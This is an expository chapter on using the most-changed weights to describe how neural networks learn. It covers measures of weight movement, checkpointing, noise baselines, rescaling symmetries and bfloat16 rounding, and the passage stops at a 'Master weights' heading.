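# Using the weights that change most during training to describe and visualise how neural networks learn

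## What it means to describe learning by the weights that change most

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, which training sets. Before training, a network that reads handwritten digits guesses at random; afterwards it gets nearly all of them right. Only the weights have changed, so whatever the network learned must lie in how they changed. One way to study learning is therefore to find the weights that changed most, follow them over the course of training, and use them as a summary of what training did. This summary takes little compute and is easy to draw, but it is harder to tell how much it explains, because a large change in a weight can have little effect on the network's output, which can also depend critically on weights that never changed.

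### How training moves a weight

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Changing each weight in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry lowers the loss, if the changes are small enough.

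Computing the gradient over all the training data at every step would be slow, so practitioners estimate it from a small random batch of examples, a minibatch. Jesus, Antunes and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of the initial configuration of weights on the training and function*, used 128 images at a time, for instance. The resulting procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). If w is a weight, g its gradient entry on the current minibatch and η a small constant, the learning rate, then each step is

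w(new) = w(old) − η · g

Most large models train with Adam, a variant of this rule. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second before multiplying by η. This division makes the step sizes more even across weights. On the first step, every weight with a non-zero gradient moves by roughly η, whether its gradient is large or tiny. A ranking of weights by distance moved therefore partly reflects the choice of optimiser.

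Weight decay complicates the ranking further. It shrinks each weight towards zero by a small fraction at every training step to discourage large values. It does this even to weights that don't affect the loss, so such a weight can end up far from its starting value for reasons unrelated to the data.

Once training is over, researchers need checkpoints to study how the weights changed. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment of training, and a weight's trajectory is the sequence of values it takes from one checkpoint to the next.

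Training can start from random weights ("from scratch") or from the weights of a network that has already been trained. The second case is called fine-tuning, and the earlier stage is called pretraining. The starting point matters because a fine-tuned model's weight changes look quite different when measured from the pretrained weights than from the original random ones. How far the weights move also does not measure how much a network has learned. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) compared ordinary supervised training from scratch with a scheme in which the network first trains on unlabelled sequences and then on labels. Across two image tasks, supervised training from scratch generally stayed much closer to the random starting weights. It also worked less well, failing to recover the useful structure that pretraining had put into the attention weights,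 which relate positions in a sequence to one another.

### Too little information, and too much

The usual record of a training run is the loss curve, a plot of the loss against the number of steps. It reduces the whole network to one average per step, which hides a great deal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large review of interpretability research, collects several examples. One is language models' ability to use earlier parts of a text. Researchers can isolate this ability by comparing the loss on the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) with the loss on the 50th. The difference changes abruptly within a narrow window of training, while the overall loss curve shows only a small bump. One proposed explanation for such cases is that a model learns many separate skills, each perhaps suddenly, but at different times depending on how often they occur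 in the data, so the overall loss falls smoothly.

Grokking is an even starker case. A small network that learns modular addition (addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) soon reaches a low loss on its training examples but performs near chance on new ones. After a long plateau, its performance on new examples rises sharply. Analysis of the network's internals shows that a general solution grows gradually throughout the plateau, alongside the memorised one, but this growth is not visible in the training loss or the test loss at the time. Weight decay appears to play a part, since in the leading account it favours whichever of the two solutions is more efficient. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative results from these toy settings carry over to the pretraining of large language models.

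The other extreme is a full record of every weight at every training step. Pythia-1.4B, a language model with about 1.4 billion weights, has 154 public checkpoints from a single run, according to *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026): the random start, every power of two up to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. Together they contain about 216 billion values, even though they leave out most steps. The main training stage of OLMo 2 7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, runs to step 928,646 in the checkpoint list of *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). Saving its weights at every step would produce about 6.5 quadrillion values, or 13 petabytes at two bytes each. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) rejects saving every step as prohibitive even for a much shorter run of about 30,000 steps, and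 saves more often early on, when behaviour changes fastest.

Nobody could look at a billion weight trajectories, even with unlimited storage. A few thousand would be manageable, and if change is concentrated in a few weights, they are the natural ones to look at. If every weight moved by about the same amount, the top one per cent would be little better than a random sample. The approach therefore depends first on how unevenly change is distributed across the weights.

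### The "Introspection" paper

In *Introspection*, an early and influential paper, Sinha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) trained small image classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They plotted histograms of how far each weight had moved, measured in two ways. The first was the final value minus the starting value. The second was the root of the average squared distance from the starting value over the whole run, chosen to catch weights that move away and come back. Most weights hardly moved, but a "very small subset" moved far more than the rest and tended to keep rising or keep falling in a predictable way. This held for a convolutional network (a type suited to images) on both datasets and for a fully connected network on MNIST, under both SGD and Adam.

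The evidence for this finding is less rigorous than its later reputation might suggest. Sinha and colleagues set no threshold for a significant change and did not say what percentage of the weights the small subset made up. Their histograms have a logarithmic count axis, which makes the few weights that changed a lot visible but makes it hard to judge by eye how rare they are. To support the claim that the trajectories are regular, they showed a handful of weights sampled from the histogram bins.

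They wanted to use this pattern to speed up training, since a program might be able to skip ahead if weights follow predictable paths. They built a tiny forecasting network with four inputs, a hidden layer of 40 units and one output. It took a single weight's values at steps 0, 0.4t, 0.7t and t, where t is the current step, and learned to predict that weight's value at step 2t. They trained it on about 800,000 weight histories from one MNIST classifier. Most weights are nearly constant, and a forecaster could do well on them by predicting no change, so they took half of the examples from the more variable half of the weights.

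They then trained other networks in the ordinary way, pausing a few times to replace every weight with its forecast. A CIFAR-10 network reached 85.7% accuracy in about 28,000 steps instead of 40,000. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, reached 72% top-5 accuracy on the much larger ImageNet dataset in 179,000 steps instead of 196,000, about 9% fewer. The forecaster had been trained only on weights from digit classifiers, so the fact that it helped at all on ImageNet is decent evidence that weight trajectories have something in common across tasks. Simpler forecasts did worse. Extending a straight line through each weight's past values gave no significant gain, and training diverged after two or three replacements if the line reached much more than 10% ahead.

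Sinha and colleagues reported that jumps very early in training tended to harm the final result. Accuracy also often dropped just after a jump and recovered over the next steps. They attributed this to the forecaster treating each weight separately, without accounting for how weights depend on one another. *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* (Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues, 2024) addressed this weakness by giving the forecaster a graph of which neurons connect to which. The new forecaster cut the number of Adam steps needed to reach a given performance by up to 50% on image and language tasks.

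None of this tested whether the few weights that moved far were the ones that mattered, because the forecaster updated every weight, including the great majority that barely move.

Later measurements have qualified both halves of the 2017 observation. Jesus and colleagues supported the first half, that most weights hardly move, by setting some of a network's starting weights to zero so that the weight matrix showed the letter "a". After 1,000 passes through a set of handwritten symbols, the letter was still readable. That network had 512 units in each hidden layer. With 256 units, training eventually broke down, the loss rose sharply, and the letter vanished. The threshold for that task was about 300 units, so the first half of the observation applies only to networks wide enough for their task. They also found that weights with large starting values were more likely to move far, usually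 further from zero. They hypothesise that training amplifies whichever weights started out slightly useful. If so, which weights change most depends partly on chance in the initial draw.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found weight movement far more predictable than the 2017 paper did, in a very different setting. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of fine-tuning in which a language model attempts problems and a program checks the answers. They fitted a straight line to each weight's trajectory. For over 70% of the weights, the line accounted for more than 70% of the variation (an R² above 0.7). When the same base model was fine-tuned on worked examples instead, the typical R² was around 0.4. Extrapolating along straight lines had helped the small classifiers very little, but here it matched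 standard training at 6.1 times the speed, provided that real training steps periodically corrected the extrapolation. So regular movement need not be limited to a few weights, and how common it is depends heavily on the kind of training.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Papers that report on changed weights tend to mix claims of very different strength. The small network that learns clock addition illustrates the differences clearly.

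Suppose a researcher compares a network's weights before and after training and reports that 5% of them account for most of the change. This claim is descriptive: it can be checked with two checkpoints and a stated measure of change, and its truth doesn't depend on how the network uses those weights.

Now suppose she returns the other 95% to their starting values, keeps the changes in the 5%, and finds that the network still adds correctly. That would support the claim that these changes are sufficient for the learned behaviour. Only an experiment on the network's performance can establish this; a histogram cannot. The network could easily fail the test. The dips in accuracy after each forecasting jump show that weights work in combination, and many small changes may add up to something that the few large ones need.

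A mechanism claim is about how the network gets its answer, and it has to predict what will happen when someone interferes with a particular part of the computation. As Barez and colleagues recount, Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 that networks trained on clock addition add using trigonometric identities, in effect treating numbers as angles. Knowing which 5% of the weights moved, or even that they suffice, would not have revealed the trigonometry. The computation also uses every weight at its final value, including those that never changed. In a fine-tuned model, these inherited weights may account for nearly all of the computation.

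*LsrIF* (2026), a paper on training language models to follow instructions with logical structure, shows how easily a description of weight changes can turn into a claim about what those changes do. It measures the relative change in each weight matrix and finds that the attention key projections, which help determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, changed more noticeably in the upper layers. It then suggests that higher layers may be more involved in adapting how the model matches tokens and routes attention. This cautiously worded idea is plausible, but it rests on what key projections generally do and the size of the change. A matrix can change a good deal without altering which tokens the model attends to.

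The word "mechanism" causes confusion because it is used in two senses. Wang and colleagues offer what they call a mechanistic account of their straight trajectories, in which the reward signal is so noisy that only frequent patterns survive the averaging, and these push the weights in a nearly constant direction. This explains why training moves the weights as it does, but not how the resulting model solves a mathematics problem, which is what "mechanism" means in interpretability and in the chapters that follow.

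### Training histories in interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do, and most of it examines finished models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this emphasis is mistaken, because a model is a snapshot of a process and its behaviour has causes in that process. Barez and colleagues, whose review shares several authors with that paper, divide work on training histories by its purpose. Some researchers want to explain how internal structures form, change and disappear during training, while others use the training history to learn about the model.

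The study of most-changed weights can serve either purpose, though it works at a finer grain than most of the methods in the review, which follow whole attention heads, internal features or scores on particular skills. As an instrument, it relies on reasoning that Barez and colleagues apply to components in general. Once researchers know when a model's behaviour changed, the parts of the network that changed in that period become candidates for the mechanism, but the timing alone doesn't confirm their role. Barez and colleagues give much the same caution about methods that locate where in a model a piece of knowledge has its strongest causal effect, although those methods start from better evidence because they intervene on the model. A part with a strong effect may still be only a small piece of a computation that the network carries out redundantly in several places.

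Two findings in the review suggest what a list of changed weights could miss. A skill can persist while the components that implement it change, so a comparison of the first and last checkpoints may mix weights from the current implementation with weights left over from an earlier one. A sudden jump in performance can also come from many components that each change gradually, so a search for weights that changed sharply at the jump may find none even though the components were changing.

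How much these gaps matter depends on the aim. Researchers in developmental interpretability want a scientific explanation of how structures form, and a descriptive signal is at best a starting point for that. Biderman and colleagues also want to predict a model's properties before training ends and to intervene when a run goes wrong. A purely descriptive measure could help with that if it reliably gave early warning. So far, almost all the evidence for early warnings inside networks is retrospective. Researchers already knew when the behaviour had changed, then went back through the checkpoints to look for signs of it.

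## Recording a training run and measuring how far each weight moved

To rank weights by how much they changed, a researcher needs a series of checkpoints and a definition of change. Different definitions rank different weights highest. A weight can also move far for reasons that have little to do with what the network learns, so the distance means little without a baseline.

### What to save, and how often

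The starting weights are the most important thing to save, because every measure of distance from the start depends on them and nobody can recover them later without the exact code and random seed. The storage needed is the number of weights times the bytes per weight times the number of checkpoints. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, used the public checkpoints of several Pythia models. At two bytes per weight, a full set took up 24 gigabytes for the model with 70 million weights and 436 gigabytes for the one with 1.4 billion. They also trained small image classifiers and saved them after every epoch (one pass through the training data). For a classifier with 2.8 million weights, 50 checkpoints at four bytes per weight take up about half a gigabyte.

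Two bytes per weight are often enough for running a model, but rounding can hide small movements. Using four bytes would double the record of the 1.4-billion-weight model to about 870 gigabytes. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires Adam's two running averages for every weight, and storing them would bring the total to about 2.6 terabytes.

Checkpoints should be closest together at the start. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* used 19 of Pythia-1.4B's 154 checkpoints, chosen at roughly even intervals on a logarithmic scale. Five fall within the first 512 steps, while the last two are 47,000 steps apart. Storing these 19 takes about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

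A record can still start too late. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) tracked how OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for program code, represents 169 pieces of the Python language, such as the keyword "for". The first checkpoint came after 1,000 steps, or 0.2% of training. By then, for 167 of the 169 pieces, 5% of the model's neurons already accounted for at least half of its squared response, so whatever produced that concentration happened before the record began.

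Uneven spacing between checkpoints makes changes harder to compare. In the later part of Wilam's record, the gap between neighbouring checkpoints grows from 5,000 to 91,000 steps, so a large change between two of them may reflect only the extra steps. Wilam therefore compared pairs early in the run with pairs late in the run, keeping the checkpoints in each pair a fixed distance apart, for instance 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

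Public checkpoints can also be wrong. Wang, Tang and Qi found that the file for step 116,000 of Pythia-1B holds weights that appear to come from a different run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are close to each other, but those at step 116,000 are far from both. A path length calculated through that file would include two large jumps that never happened. Plotting the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints is a quick way to catch such errors.

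A researcher who controls the run can avoid much of this storage. The training program can keep a running sum of the step sizes for each weight, which gives the exact path length and requires storing only one extra number per weight. It can also log a random sample of weights at every step. A sample of 100,000 weights over Pythia's 143,000 steps takes up 57 gigabytes at four bytes per value. Such a sample shows well how movement is distributed, but it will miss nearly all of the weights that moved most.

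### Four measures of change

Let w(0), w(1), …, w(T) be the values of one weight at successive checkpoints, and let m be their average. Four common measures of its movement are:

net change = w(T) − w(0)

path length = |w(1) − w(0)| + |w(2) − w(1)| + … + |w(T) − w(T−1)|

relative change = |w(T) − w(0)| / |w(0)|

variance = the average of (w(t) − m)² over all checkpoints

Rankings by net change usually ignore the sign of the change. Three example weights, each recorded at five checkpoints, show how much the choice of measure matters. Weight A rises from 0.01 to 0.21 in equal steps of 0.05. Weight B rises from 1.00 to 1.30 in equal steps of 0.075. Weight C alternates between 0.50 and 0.90, starting and ending at 0.50.

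| Weight | Net change | Path length | Relative change | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 20 (2,000%) | 0.005 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 (30%) | 0.011 |
| C | 0 | 1.60 | 0 | 0.038 |

B had the largest net change, C the longest path and highest variance, and A the largest relative change. Sinha and colleagues' second measure is the square root of the average squared distance from the starting value. It is also highest for C, at 0.25, compared with 0.18 for B and 0.12 for A.

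*The Reference Matters* (2026) writes out the net change under plain gradient descent as minus the learning rate times the sum of all the gradients during training. A weight therefore has a large net change if its gradient was large and mostly kept the same sign. The path length instead adds up the sizes of the gradients regardless of sign, so it is also large for a weight that training kept pushing back and forth.

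Dividing the net change by the path length gives a number between 0 and 1 that measures how straight the movement was. It is 1 for A and B and 0 for C. Wang, Tang and Qi use the same ratio for whole groups of weights and call it movement directedness. If a weight made n independent random moves of similar size, the ratio would typically be around 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 moves, so a low value need not mean that a weight was especially unsteady.

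Path length depends heavily on how often the weights were saved. With only the first, third and fifth checkpoints, C is 0.50 each time and appears never to have moved. Adding checkpoints can raise the measured path length but never lower it, so any figure from saved checkpoints is a lower bound. For a weight that moves up or down at random by the same amount at every step, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would show only about a fortieth of the true path length. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) found that the path of SGD is fractal over certain ranges, somewhat like a coastline whose measured length depends on the ruler. Path lengths are comparable only when measured with the same checkpoint spacing.

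Relative change is unreliable for weights that start near zero. Networks usually draw their starting weights from a distribution centred on zero, and if it is Gaussian, about 1% of them start at less than an eightieth of the typical size. Even a small random movement gives these weights a large relative change, and for a weight that starts at exactly zero the measure is undefined. A ranking by relative change may therefore mostly pick out weights that happened to start small. Dividing each weight's change by the typical starting size in its matrix, instead of by the weight's own starting size, avoids this.

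Variance ignores the order of the values. A weight that goes 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.90, 0.90 jumps once and stays there, but it has the same variance as C. Unevenly spaced checkpoints also distort variance. Pythia has 11 of its 154 checkpoints in the first 512 steps, so a plain average takes 7% of its values from less than 0.4% of training. Weighting each checkpoint by the number of steps it represents corrects this.

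### What moves a weight besides learning

Suppose two weights have steady gradients of 0.01 and 0.00001, and the learning rate is 0.001. After 1,000 steps of SGD, the first has moved 0.01 and the second 0.00001. Under Adam, which evens out the step sizes, both have moved about 1, but moving the first lowered the loss about a thousand times as much as moving the second. Measures of loss credit try to capture this difference.

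Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, worked out the typical step sizes when random noise dominates the gradient. With SGD, the step grows in proportion to the gradient. With AdamW, the version of Adam that most large language models use, the gradient's size drops out of the formula. A typical step is

η · √((1 − β) / (1 + β))

where η is the learning rate and β sets how long Adam's average of past gradients lasts. At the usual β of 0.9, this is about 0.23η. Steps are smaller than η because noisy gradients partly cancel in the average. However, each gradient also affects many later steps, and its contributions add up to about η in total. After D steps of pure noise, a weight is therefore typically about η√D from where it began.

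The learning-rate schedule also affects how far weights move. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) trained diffusion models, a type of generative network, and measured how far all the weights together moved over windows of 1,000 steps late in training. The distance averaged 68.4 with a constant learning rate and 0.85, about 80 times less, with one that decayed along a cosine curve. According to the paper, a larger displacement need not mean more effective training, since it may reflect useful progress, random motion or both. Comparing the distance moved early and late in a run without accounting for the learning rate would mostly show the effect of the schedule.

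How far weight decay alone moves a weight depends on its strength and on the learning rate. The AdamW update, as *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) writes it, is in essence

w(new) = (1 − ηλ) · w(old) − η · (averaged gradient / typical gradient size)

where λ is the strength of the decay. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical value for large language models. A weight whose gradient is always zero shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ at every step. This can happen to the input entries for a token that never occurs in the training text. With the Pythia settings that Wang, Tang and Qi list, such a weight would lose about four-fifths of its starting value in the 1.4-billion-weight model, and over 99.9% in the 70-million-weight model, which trained with a learning rate five times higher.

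The decay also affects weights that do learn. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) shows that a weight under AdamW is a moving average of its past updates, in which older updates count for exponentially less. The timescale is 1/(ηλ) steps, or about 33,000 steps for a learning rate η of 0.0003 and a decay λ of 0.1. In a run several times longer than this, little of the starting value remains in the final weight. The net change still subtracts that starting value, so a weight can rank high simply because it started far from zero. An early movement that was useful at the time may also have faded before the final checkpoint.

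Random variation between minibatches keeps weights moving after learning has stopped. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) gave five fully trained image classifiers ten more epochs of training. The steps stayed about the same size, and the distance from the weights at the start of those epochs kept growing as a power of the number of steps, although performance had converged. A longer run thus produces more movement even if the network learns nothing new.

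Weights may not move as far during training as they would in a random walk. In the one layer of OpenCoder-1.5B that Wilam checked, the weights moved 0.51 to 0.67 times as far as a free random walk over 1,000 steps. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the figure was 0.65 early in training and 0.30 late, which suggests that steps increasingly cancelled one another. Wang, Tang and Qi found something similar in Pythia when they measured how often a weight's latest change between checkpoints had the same sign as its change over the next five. Independent steps would agree half of the time. In the large weight matrices of the 70-million-weight model, agreement fell to about 43% at its lowest, so these weights reversed direction more often than chance would predict. Biases and normalisation parameters, a tiny share of the model, moved more steadily. In reinforcement learning on verifiable problems, by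 contrast, weights follow nearly straight trajectories, so distance is a weaker clue in pretraining.

Another of Wilam's measurements is evidence against assuming that important neurons must have moved further. For each piece of Python, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded to it most. For the 16 pieces where a test was possible, removing these neurons typically raised the loss at the relevant points in the code more than removing random ones did. Yet the weights of the strongly responding neurons moved about as far as those of randomly chosen neurons in the same layer, to within 1.4%. This result comes from one layer of one model, and averaging over a whole neuron could hide a few individual weights that moved far.

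One response is to look for movement that persists. *Search Spaces for Neural Model Training* (2021) found that weights that ended up large stayed correlated with their own earlier values for much of training, while small ones moved almost at random, and conjectured that lasting correlations are a sign of learning. This is reasonable, but weight decay also produces smooth, lasting movement, so persistence alone cannot show that the data caused the movement.

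### One function, many sets of weights

A deeper problem is that different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) gives the simplest case. A ReLU unit multiplies each input by an incoming weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. An outgoing weight then multiplies that output. Multiplying all the incoming weights by 10 makes the unit's output ten times larger, and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 cancels this. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the general rule for deep networks, where the unit's bias must be multiplied by the same factor as its incoming weights.

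This can reverse a ranking. Suppose training moves an incoming weight from 0.2 to 0.3 and an outgoing weight from 2.0 to 2.2, so the outgoing weight moves twice as far. After the tenfold rescaling of both checkpoints, the incoming weight goes from 2 to 3 and the outgoing weight from 0.20 to 0.22, so the incoming weight moves 50 times as far. At each checkpoint, the rescaled network computes the same function as the original. The relative changes, 50% and 10%, are the same in both versions, which is an advantage of that measure. The product of the two weights also changes in the same way in both versions, from 0.4 to 0.66.

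*Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that the rescaling also changes how fast the incoming and outgoing weights move relative to each other during training. In the tenfold example, the gradient for an incoming weight becomes ten times smaller while the weight itself becomes ten times larger. As a fraction of the weight, its SGD step is 100 times smaller, and the outgoing weight's is 100 times larger. Two networks that behave identically at the start can therefore have very different most-changed weights at the end, and may also learn different functions.

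Some weights in language models can also be rescaled without changing the output, even when the model doesn't use ReLU. For example, attention depends on the product of queries and keys, so doubling every query weight and halving every key weight has no effect on the output unless the model normalises queries and keys separately.

Normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside a network to a standard range, also let some weights change with little effect on the output. If batch normalisation directly follows a neuron's weighted sum, multiplying all of that neuron's incoming weights by the same positive number has practically no effect on the output. Layer normalisation allows this only for a whole layer at once, according to Kosson and colleagues. They argue that the direction of the weights is what matters here, so they measure the angle between a neuron's weights before and after a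 change. If a neuron followed by batch normalisation has two weights that go from (3, 4) to (6, 8), they have moved a distance of 5, but the angle is zero and the output is practically unchanged.

The scale of the weights would also drift even if every gradient were random. Kosson and colleagues calculate that under AdamW, noise and weight decay push the weights of such a neuron towards a typical size of √(η/(2λ)), or about 0.04 with a learning rate η of 0.0003 and a weight decay λ of 0.1. In neurons that start with larger weights, the weights shrink towards that size, and in neurons that start with smaller ones, they grow.

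Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the network's function unchanged. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) describes this as a second classic symmetry alongside rescaling. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10^1166 equivalent orderings. This causes no trouble within a single run, since each neuron keeps its place. But neuron 17 in one run has no particular connection to neuron 17 in another run that started from different random weights, so it makes no sense to ask whether the same weights changed most in both.

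A fair comparison of two runs first has to match up their neurons. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Git Re-Basin, a 2023 method that looks for the reordering of neurons that best aligns two trained networks. Starting both runs from the same weights avoids the problem at first, but the runs may still drift apart. *On the weight dynamics of learning networks* (Sharafi, Martin and Hallerberg, 2024) reports on thousands of tiny trained networks with only nine adjustable values each. Of the runs with ReLU units, 33% were chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the weights tended to grow, compared with 62% of the runs with tanh, a smoother alternative. Results from such small networks are weak evidence of how common chaos is in large ones.

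### Choosing a cut-off

After scoring every weight, researchers have to decide how many count as most changed. Taking the top 1% of the whole network favours the matrices that move furthest overall, perhaps because of their scale or learning rate. Taking the top 1% of each layer prevents this, but selects weights even from layers that barely moved. A fixed threshold, such as every weight that moved more than 0.01, lets the size of the set vary, which helps show whether change became more widespread. However, a longer run or a higher learning rate will usually produce a larger set.

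No cut-off is right for every purpose, so it makes sense to repeat the analysis with several and be suspicious of any result about changed weights that appears at only one, such as the top 3%. Wilam studied which neurons responded to each piece of Python code using six cut-offs, from the top 1% to every neuron above the noise level, and the main conclusion held at all of them.

Any overlap between the most-changed weights and another set also needs a comparison with chance. If two unrelated sets each contain 10% of the weights, about 10% of either one will lie in the other. Wang, Tang and Qi made this comparison in Pythia-70M for groups of weights whose movement was unusually predictable. They scored each weight by summing its changes, each multiplied by the weight's current value, and measured how far the groups overlapped with equally large sets of top-scoring weights. In the matrices that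 produce attention's queries, keys and values, the overlap was 4 times chance at step 70,000 and 9 times at step 129,000. In the matrix that produces attention's output, it was below chance at the later step, so a figure from one type of matrix would have misrepresented the model.

### How much concentration noise produces

If weights moved purely at random, the 10% that moved most would account for 44% of all squared movement, so finding the same figure in a training run doesn't show that training is highly selective.

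To see why, assume that the net changes are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and divide them by their standard deviation. Call the result x. Its density is φ(x) = e^(−x²/2) / √(2π), and the average of x² is 1. Now choose the cut-off c so that a fraction p of the weights has |x| greater than c. The share of the squared movement that these weights hold is

share = 2 · ∫ x² φ(x) dx, taken from c to infinity

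The slope of φ at x is −x φ(x), so integration by parts turns the integral into c φ(c) plus the area under φ beyond c. That area is p/2, which gives

share = p + 2c · φ(c)

For the top 10%, c is 1.645 and φ(c) is 0.103, so the share is 0.10 + 0.34 = 0.44. For the top 1%, c is 2.576 and φ(c) is 0.0145, so the share is 0.010 + 0.075 = 0.085, or about 8%. The top half of the weights would hold 93%.

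The right comparison depends on the measure. If we add up absolute rather than squared net changes, the top 10% of weights would account for 26% of the total. The share is much lower for path length, because random variation averages out over many intervals. With 100 independent Gaussian movements per weight, the 10% of weights with the longest paths would account for about 11% of the total path length.

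Concentration well above these levels means that a few weights moved further than expected from a single Gaussian. This could simply be because different parts of the network move by different amounts, so it isn't enough to show that a few particular weights carry what the network learned. If half of the weights move by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the other half by Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3, the top 10% overall account for about 58% of the squared movement and the top 1% for about 13%, even though no individual weight is special. Repeating the calculation within each matrix removes much of this effect, though rows and columns can differ in the same way. Weight decay can also make a few weights with large starting values move far, so it helps to subtract the shrinkage that decay alone would have caused.

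If the excess remains after these corrections, a second run from the same starting weights with the data in a different order can show whether it repeats. Two unrelated top 10% sets would share about 10% of their members. A much larger overlap would suggest that something common to both runs, such as the data or the starting weights, makes these weights move more. A small overlap is harder to interpret, because the runs may have learned the same thing with different weights.

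Some evidence suggests that concentrated movement can be organised rather than accidental. Wang, Tang and Qi examined random groups of weights from the query, key and value matrices of Pythia-70M at step 25,000. The 1% of weights with the largest updates accounted for much more of the squared movement in some groups than in others. The larger their share, the more closely the group's next movements followed its recent ones, with a correlation of 0.996. The researchers interpret this as a small set of weights moving together across the attention heads. This is a single measurement from one run, and they explicitly decline to draw conclusions about mechanism from it.

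A network may have learned something even if its weight movements match the Gaussian figures. Training may have usefully changed thousands of weights at once, with each change too small to stand out from the noise, and a ranking of individual weights would not reveal it.

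## Checking whether a small set of changed weights is an effect of number format

If training left most weights at exactly their old values, the changed weights would form a natural set, and nobody would need to choose a cut-off. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from scores or preferences rather than from answers to copy, changed only 5% to 30% of the weights. Later measurements showed that nearly every weight moves, but that most of the movements are too small to show in the number format these models use.

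### The sparse subnetwork

Mukherjee and colleagues mainly compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning, covering ten models and seven training algorithms. For each pair, they calculated the update sparsity, the fraction of weights with the same stored value in both files. The files held the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and they treated two values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. By that standard, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86.0% were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Their appendix includes an exception to this pattern, Mistral-ORPO-alpha, in which only 53% of the weights stayed the same.

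Almost every matrix had a similar proportion of changed weights, except in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The weight differences had nearly full rank, so a small number of directions could not reproduce them exactly.

Different runs tended to change the same weights. Two runs that differed only in their random seed each changed about 37% of the weights. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, this overlap was 59%, compared with 23% expected by chance.

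Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the same starting model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. They did this for DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and for PRIME, which scores a model's own attempts at mathematics problems. The retrained models matched the originally trained ones in 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Their average scores were also slightly higher, at 41.9 instead of 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 instead of 69.8 for PRIME.

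This is less surprising than it sounds, because the frozen weights were the ones whose stored values came out the same anyway, so freezing them changed the final model little. The PRIME scores come from a 500-problem test, and each has a standard error of about two points. The researchers also report that all the weights agreed at a looser tolerance of 0.0001. But at their learning rate of 0.0000005, Adam would typically need about 200 steps in the same direction to move a weight that far, so many weights would probably match the starting model at that tolerance too. A stricter sufficiency test has to keep or remove changes that the stored model contains.

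### How bfloat16 rounds

A bfloat16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa, which holds the binary digits after the leading 1. The size of a weight is

|w| = 2^e · (1 + m/128)

where e is a whole number and m runs from 0 to 127. The format therefore has 128 evenly spaced values from one power of two up to the next, with a gap of 2^(e−7) between neighbours. The gap doubles at every power of two, so it grows with the size of the weight.

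A weight of 0.01 lies between 2^(−7), or about 0.0078, and 2^(−6), or about 0.0156, where the gap between representable values is 2^(−14), or about 0.00006. An update of 0.0001 is larger than this gap, so it changes the stored value. Adding the same update to a weight of 0.75 gives 0.7501, which rounds back to 0.75 because the gap is 2^(−8), or about 0.004, for weights between 0.5 and 1.

| Weight | Gap between stored values | Change in stored value after adding 0.0001 | Updates of 0.0001 needed to change it |
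|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.000099 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.000061 | 0.00012 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.00049 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.0039 | 0 | 20 |

A change shows only if it exceeds half the gap, or between 1/512 and 1/256 of the weight's size. The last column assumes that the small updates add up somewhere other than in bfloat16. If the program stored only the rounded bfloat16 result each time, the weight of 0.75 would still be 0.75 after a million such updates.

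### Master weights

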